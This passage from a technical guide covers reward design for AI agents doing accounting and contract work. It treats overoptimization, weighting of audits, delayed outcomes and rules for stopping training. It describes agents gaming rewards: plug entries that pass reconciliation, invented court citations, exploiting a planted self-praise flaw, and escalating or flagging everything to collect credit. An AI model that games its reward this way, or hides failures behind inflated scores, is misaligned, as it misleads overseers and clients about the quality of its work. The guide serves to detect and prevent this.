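Escalating a matter that can't be settled from the records should still earn full credit. If these matters make up a tenth of the total, an agent that escalates everything averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 on the check. An agent that correctly settles 80% of the other matters and escalates the rest averages 0.93, so looking for the answer raises its score. The developer should score each matter separately. With one check score for the whole close, an agent could escalate 20 matters and lose no more credit than it would for escalating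 one.

The right score for escalation also depends on the other rules. If the agent's failed attempts usually end in unsupported entries, trying earns only 0.9 × *p* on average, and at an escalation score of 0.6 the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 78%. A stricter condition therefore makes escalation more attractive even if the escalation score stays the same. On practice files, the developer can track the share of answerable matters that the agent escalates, and lower the score if that share keeps rising without a drop in accuracy.

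### A shorter version for contract review

For contracts, the check is the share of quotations and citations that are genuine. An attempt gets 0 if it invents an authority or misses a serious risk. Each needless question or harmless flag costs 0.01, a hundredth of the most that missing a serious risk can cost. Four reviews of the draft with the liability cap might score:

| Attempt | Check | Rubric | Equal weights | With conditions | Advantage |
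|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what the cap leaves uncovered and asks the client to decide | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.47 |
| Gives similar advice but supports it with an invented court decision | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Gives the first review's advice but adds eight routine drafting questions | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 | +0.39 |
| Refers the whole draft to a lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.43 |

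The last review passes the check only because it quotes nothing. Under the definition of a successful review, the drafting questions incur a penalty but the question about the cap doesn't. A penalty of 0.01 is too small to deter a review that flags every clause, because a review with 40 harmless flags would still receive 0.50. The reward needs a separate condition for such reviews, for example a reward of 0 if the serious risks don't come first.

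## Checking the reward against later outcomes and revising it

The average reward will climb during training whether or not the work improves, whatever rule combines the signals. To find out whether the work is improving, a developer has to compare the reward with judgements or outcomes that were not used in training. The comparison has to be repeated, because a reward that tracked quality in the first week may not do so in the fourth.

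### How proxy and reference scores part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization, which developers had often seen but seldom quantified. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimized answers against a small model and tracked the scores the large model gave them.

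The proxy score kept climbing, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curves, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the policy's answers are now than they were under the starting policy. With *d* as its square root, the reference score followed

- *d*(α − β*d*) when a program picked the best of *n* answers by proxy score;
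- *d*(α − β log *d*) under reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives 0.75 at *d* = 1, peaks at 1.0 at *d* = 2, and returns to zero at *d* = 4. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives *d* = 2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and his co-authors fitted the first formula to results from picking the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000.

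Ordinary noise causes part of the gap between the scores. If a proxy equals quality plus an independent error of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, choosing high proxy scores selects for error as much as for quality. Each point gained on the proxy then brings, on average, half a point of quality. Real quality never falls under that model, and Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they found mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the developer also needs to know the level of real quality.

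Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help much. Training settled earlier, but the reference score at any given distance from that point stayed the same, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run sooner. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preferences.

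More labelled data moves the peak slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the square root of log *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak, though log *M* without the root did almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to this root, going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 would raise it by 13%. An accounting firm can't expect to buy its way past the peak with more expert labels. It also needs a minimum to begin with, as the reward models of Gao and colleagues were barely better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons.

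In both studies a model supplied the reference score, so neither covers the mistakes human judges make. Aouad and colleagues also selected among existing answers rather than training policies. Developers need to know where the curve peaks, but that is less well established than the curve's shape.

### Which errors in the reward do harm

No proxy agrees with the reference grade everywhere, and correcting every disagreement would waste expert time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which disagreements matter by analysing how training shifts probability between outputs. In the simplest case, the push towards a kind of output equals its probability multiplied by its advantage. A mediocre output the policy often produces can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one it rarely produces.

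Suppose 2% of an agent's closes are complete, 30% reconcile the bank but omit the accruals, and 68% are bad. Using the rewards from one of the paper's experiments, these earn 1, 0.8 and −1:

| Reward for the partial close | Mean reward | Push towards complete closes | Push towards partial closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, its true value | −0.42 | 0.02 × 1.42 = 0.028 | 0.30 × 1.22 = 0.366 |
| −1, an error | −0.96 | 0.02 × 1.96 = 0.039 | 0.30 × (−0.04) = −0.012 |

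With the accurate reward, the agent moves towards partial closes 13 times as strongly as towards complete ones. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near such work for an arbitrarily long time if the best work is rare enough at the start. Scoring the partial close too low removes the attraction. Applied to a month-end close, their categories look like this:

| Error in the reward | Example | Effect |
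|---|---|---|
| Bad work scores above good work | A plug entry passes the reconciliation | Harmful: the agent learns it |
| Common bad work gets a middling score | Pasted notes earn half marks | Harmful: the agent may stall there |
| Bad work gets the wrong score, but one still below average | An unreadable file gets 0.1 instead of 0 | Usually harmless |
| Work that the agent almost never produces gets the wrong score | The checks accept an altered bank statement | Harmless at first |
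| Common mediocre work scores too low | A close without accruals gets 0 | Can help |

The case in the fourth row needs monitoring because the proof that rare errors are harmless covers only a fixed length of training. For an error to stay harmless in a longer run, the output it affects must be exponentially rarer. This fits the planted self-praise flaw described earlier, which a policy began to exploit only at step 478.

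The last row complicates the case for partial credit. The researchers trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a single point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one from half points, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. But in some cases of this kind, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Hard tasks still need partial credit at first, but a stricter reward is probably worth testing once complete successes begin to appear. Honest escalation should keep its credit, because without it an agent may learn to guess instead.

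The theory assumes a much simpler model than a real agent, with exact updates and a single task. A more directly applicable experiment in the same paper trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and compared the real improvement with each reward model's accuracy at ranking answers. Even when the measure of accuracy ignored errors that were probably harmless, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A grader that agrees well with experts on a fixed set of files may therefore train a worse agent than a grader that agrees less well. A short training run with each grader, followed by audits, is a better test.

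### Estimating real quality from a sample

A small sample of audits can correct the average of a biased proxy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two in a way that survey statisticians have long used under the name of the difference estimator:

estimated quality = mean proxy over all files + mean of (reference − proxy) over a random sample of audited files.

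Suppose an agent completes 2,000 files with a mean proxy score of 0.86. Experts audit 100 of them at random. Those 100 have a mean proxy score of 0.87 and a mean reference grade of 0.74, so the estimate is

0.86 + (0.74 − 0.87) = 0.73.

The estimate is a little below the experts' average of 0.74 because the audited files had slightly higher proxy scores than the rest.

The standard error is

√(variance of the differences / 100 + variance of the proxy / 2,000).

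If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the first term is 0.25 / √100 = 0.025, and the second adds almost nothing. A 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.78. With the audits alone, the standard error would be the standard deviation of the reference grades divided by 10. If that standard deviation is 0.30, the firm would need 144 audits to reach the same precision without the proxy scores, so using them saves 44 audits. If it is 0.25 or less, using them saves no audits.

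Repeating the estimate during training shows whether the reward still means anything:

| Training step | Mean proxy | Mean difference in 100 audits | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.86 | −0.13 | 0.73 |
| 600 | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.66 |

Between steps 400 and 600, quality fell by 0.07 even though the proxy rose by the same amount. The difference between two such quality estimates has a standard error of about 0.035, so the fall is barely large enough to take seriously. Detecting a fall of 0.03 with the same confidence would take about 560 audits at each step.

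The method requires a proxy that is independent of the audited files. If engineers repaired a grader using those same 100 files, it will agree with the experts more on those files than on others, and the estimate will be too high. Each new version of the policy also needs fresh audits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which deals with pass-or-fail graders, warns that corrections based on small samples can be unstable, and that a mismatch between the checked answers and the ones under evaluation can cause a bias that the paper's diagnostics would miss. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) claims that its correction still works despite such a mismatch, under a mild assumption about the grader. Training against the grader changes which mistakes the grader makes, so a developer shouldn't rely on that assumption here.

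### When some files were more likely to be audited

The audit plan described earlier deliberately looks hardest where it expects trouble. Averaging the differences it finds would make the agent look worse than it is. The inverse-probability weighting that Li and colleagues applied to penalties corrects the estimate too:

estimated quality = mean proxy + (1 / number of files) × sum of (reference − proxy) / audit probability.

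Suppose 200 of the 2,000 files are risky and have a 50% chance of an audit, while the other 1,800 have a 5% chance:

| Files | Audited | Mean difference | Weight of each audit | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | −0.40 | 2 | −80 |
| Ordinary | 90 | −0.10 | 20 | −180 |

The weighted correction is −260 / 2,000 = −0.13, and the estimate is again 0.73. The unweighted average of the 190 differences is −0.26, which would give an estimate of 0.60. Weighting cannot account for a group of files that had no chance of being audited, which is another reason to spend part of the budget on files chosen at random.

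*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighted estimate to choose between systems, such as two versions of a support agent. A model grader scores every case, and an expert audits some of them at about 20 times the cost. The paper proves that grader scores alone can't identify the better system when the grader's bias differs between systems. If agent A scores 0.80 and agent B scores 0.78, A may be better, or the grader may overrate A's style by 0.05, and even a million more scores wouldn't show which is true.

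Their procedure repeatedly compares the leading system with its closest challenger and stops once the intervals around the two estimates no longer overlap. It directs more audits to the kinds of case where the disagreement between grader and expert varies most. If the variance of the disagreement is five times as high in one group as in another, the best plan is to audit the first group √5, or about 2.2, times as often. In simulations, this roughly halved the total cost compared with auditing at a uniform rate.

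The results on real text are mixed, and telling good systems apart still takes many audits when they perform similarly. In a test with customer support tickets, the procedure picked the best of three set-ups in all 40 trials while auditing a tenth of the cases. But the three classified tickets about equally well, and most of the difference between them came from a penalty for long answers, which a program can calculate. The procedure identified the best of six chat models, as judged by human votes, in only 32% of trials, compared with 17% for guessing. In a third test, the best designs scored about 0.015 higher than the next best, and the procedure chose one of them in 75% of trials with 6% of cases audited and in 85% with half audited.

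Audits that have not come back also need care. If experts take longer over bad files, the verdicts that return first will be too favourable. Ao and colleagues widen the interval by

pending audits / (lowest audit probability × number of files).

With ten audits pending, a lowest probability of 5% and 2,000 files, that adds 0.10 on each side, four times the standard error in the earlier example. The method picked the right system in all 60 trials with real models, and most of those trials had delayed audits. But one of the two systems was right every time and the other about 7% of the time, so the trials show only that delays did no harm in an easy case.

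### Failures that have not surfaced yet

Real outcomes bring a longer version of the same delay. Suppose a firm's agent prepared 1,000 tax filings a year ago, and the authority has since corrected six. The obvious failure rate is 0.6%. But if the firm's older filings show that only 30% of eventual corrections surface within a year, the six stand for about 20:

6 / (1,000 × 0.30) = 2%.

With only six events, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.4%. When filings differ in age, the firm calculates the divisor by adding up, for each filing, the share of corrections expected to have surfaced by that age. Another 1,000 filings that are two years old would raise the divisor from 300 to 900, because 60% of corrections surface within two years.

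Online advertisers met this problem early because a customer may buy something weeks after clicking on an advertisement. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) describes purchases that follow up to a month later. As *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains, his method treats a click without a purchase as unlabelled, where a simpler method would call it a failure to buy. One model predicts the probability *p* that the event will ever happen, and another predicts the delay, which follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. For tax filings, the two kinds of record then have these likelihoods:

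- corrected after time *t*: *p* × λ*e*^(−λ*t*);
- not corrected by time *t*: (1 − *p*) + *p* × *e*^(−λ*t*).

The second line adds the chance that the filing is sound to the chance that it will be corrected later. With *p* = 2% and 30% of corrections surfacing in the first year, a filing that has gone a year without a correction still has a 1.4% chance of a later one. A predictor of corrections should be trained on that probability instead of a label that marks the filing as a success.

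The exponential assumption fits accounting poorly because a year-end audit reveals many errors within a few weeks, and tax corrections may cluster before a legal deadline. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead estimates the pattern of delays from the data. Its model predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real dataset. A firm with few corrections can do something similar by tabulating the share of them that had surfaced after each quarter.

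Both approaches assume that new cases will surface at the same pace as old ones. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that methods for delayed feedback often depend on this assumption. If the tax authority loses staff and only 15% of corrections now surface within a year, six corrections imply a rate of 4%, but a firm still using the old table would report 2%.

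Audits that find no failures leave more doubt than people expect. If 1% of an agent's files were seriously wrong, 300 random audits would still all come back clean about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). So 300 clean audits give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits. These figures assume the auditor notices every serious fault; if the auditor notices only 80% of them, the limit from 300 audits rises to about 1.25%.

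### What to record when the agent acts

Most of these calculations are impossible if the firm reconstructs the data years later. For each piece of live work it should save:

- the complete file as the agent saw it, with the date and the version of the policy;
- every proxy score, with the version of the check, rubric or predictor that produced it;
- the probability of an audit, even if no audit followed;
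- the law, accounting rules and client instructions then in force;
- whether the client used the work, and what a person changed first.

The probability of an audit is easy to forget to record, and it can't be recovered from a list of audited files. When an outcome arrives, the firm adds to the record the date of the event, the date the firm learned of it, and the result of the reviewer's second look at the file.

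### When to refit a predictor

Waiting for complete outcomes before refitting a predictor gives accurate labels, but for work that an old policy did, while refitting at once uses recent data in which many failures are still hidden. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the same trade-off in advertising. A firm can notice that a predictor has gone wrong before final outcomes arrive by comparing the failures seen so far with the number expected by now. If a predictor gave 5,000 closes an average failure rate of 2%, and 30% of failures normally surface in the time that has passed, the firm should have seen about 30, give or take five or six by chance. Fifty failures would be a good reason to refit, after checking whether errors are just coming to light faster.

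The new fit can allow for outcomes that haven't arrived by reweighting the training examples. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) does this and reports better predictions than an existing method. The number of failures matters more than the number of files. A failure rate estimated from six failures has a relative standard error of about 41%, compared with 18% for one estimated from 30. A firm with only six failures would do better to read those files than to fit a model to them.

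Refreshing the proxy can also let training go further. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into *k* stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final reference score, so going from one stage to two would help as much as going from two to four. They derived this from their curves and did not test it, and refreshing the proxy does not reduce the loss from random noise. A refitted predictor also has to meet the surrogacy assumption again for the policy that will train against it.

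### When the law changes

A rule change can make previously correct labels wrong. Suppose the law let a company deduct only part of a machine's price in the first year, and the tax authority corrected returns that deducted all of it. If the law allows the full deduction from January 1, a predictor fitted to the old returns will keep penalizing full deductions even though they are now correct.

When a rule changes, the firm should remove the outcomes that depended on the old rule and keep the rest, such as those caused by a missing invoice. Practice files with known answers are easier to keep using, because a program can recalculate the answers under the new law. If the authority only changes which returns it examines, the right answers stay the same, but the firm needs to re-estimate the table of delays and the chance of detection. The SPAC restatements of 2021 fall somewhere between these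 cases, and a predictor trained on them without dates would have scored SPACs in general as unreliable.

### When to stop training or retire a proxy

The developer should choose the conditions for stopping before the run begins, when nobody has a launch date to defend. Nobody has tested these particular responses on professional agents, so they are starting points:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
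| The proxy gap widens but estimated quality still rises | Continue, with more audits |
| Estimated quality is two standard errors below its best | Pause and double the audits; if they confirm the fall, return to the best saved policy |
| The agent has found a new way to commit an act that fails an attempt outright | Stop, add a check, and search saved attempts for the first case |
| Audits return too late to cover the current policy | Pause until they catch up |

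Doubling the number of audits before going back guards against false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and is repeated independently at 12 points in a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The intervals that Ao and colleagues use stay valid however often someone checks them, but they are wider than intervals designed for a single check.

The developer should retire a proxy when its differences from the reference grade vary as much as the reference grades themselves, because the audits alone would then teach the developer as much. The proxy may fail sooner among high-scoring attempts, which are the ones training now produces, so the developer should test it on those separately. Another sign that a proxy should be retired is that the gap between it and the reference grade reopens after every repair. A check that nearly every attempt passes, such as the reconciliation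 test, may no longer separate one attempt from another, but it should stay as a required condition because removing it would let the old errors return.

### A measure kept out of training

At least one measure should never affect the reward, the repair of a grader or the choice between saved policies. Choosing between policies is itself a mild form of optimization. If 20 saved policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.025, the best-looking one will appear about 0.047 better than it is, on average, through luck alone. The developer therefore needs a fresh sample to certify a run's result and can't rely on the audits that guided the run.

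For the month-end close, the adjustments that year-end auditors make for a randomly chosen fifth of clients are a good held-out check, provided engineers never use those clients' outcomes to refit the reward. For contract review, the check could be a lawyer's independent list of the serious risks in each draft, made for a set of files that no engineer has opened. If engineers later study those files to find out what went wrong, they should treat them as training data and set aside new ones.
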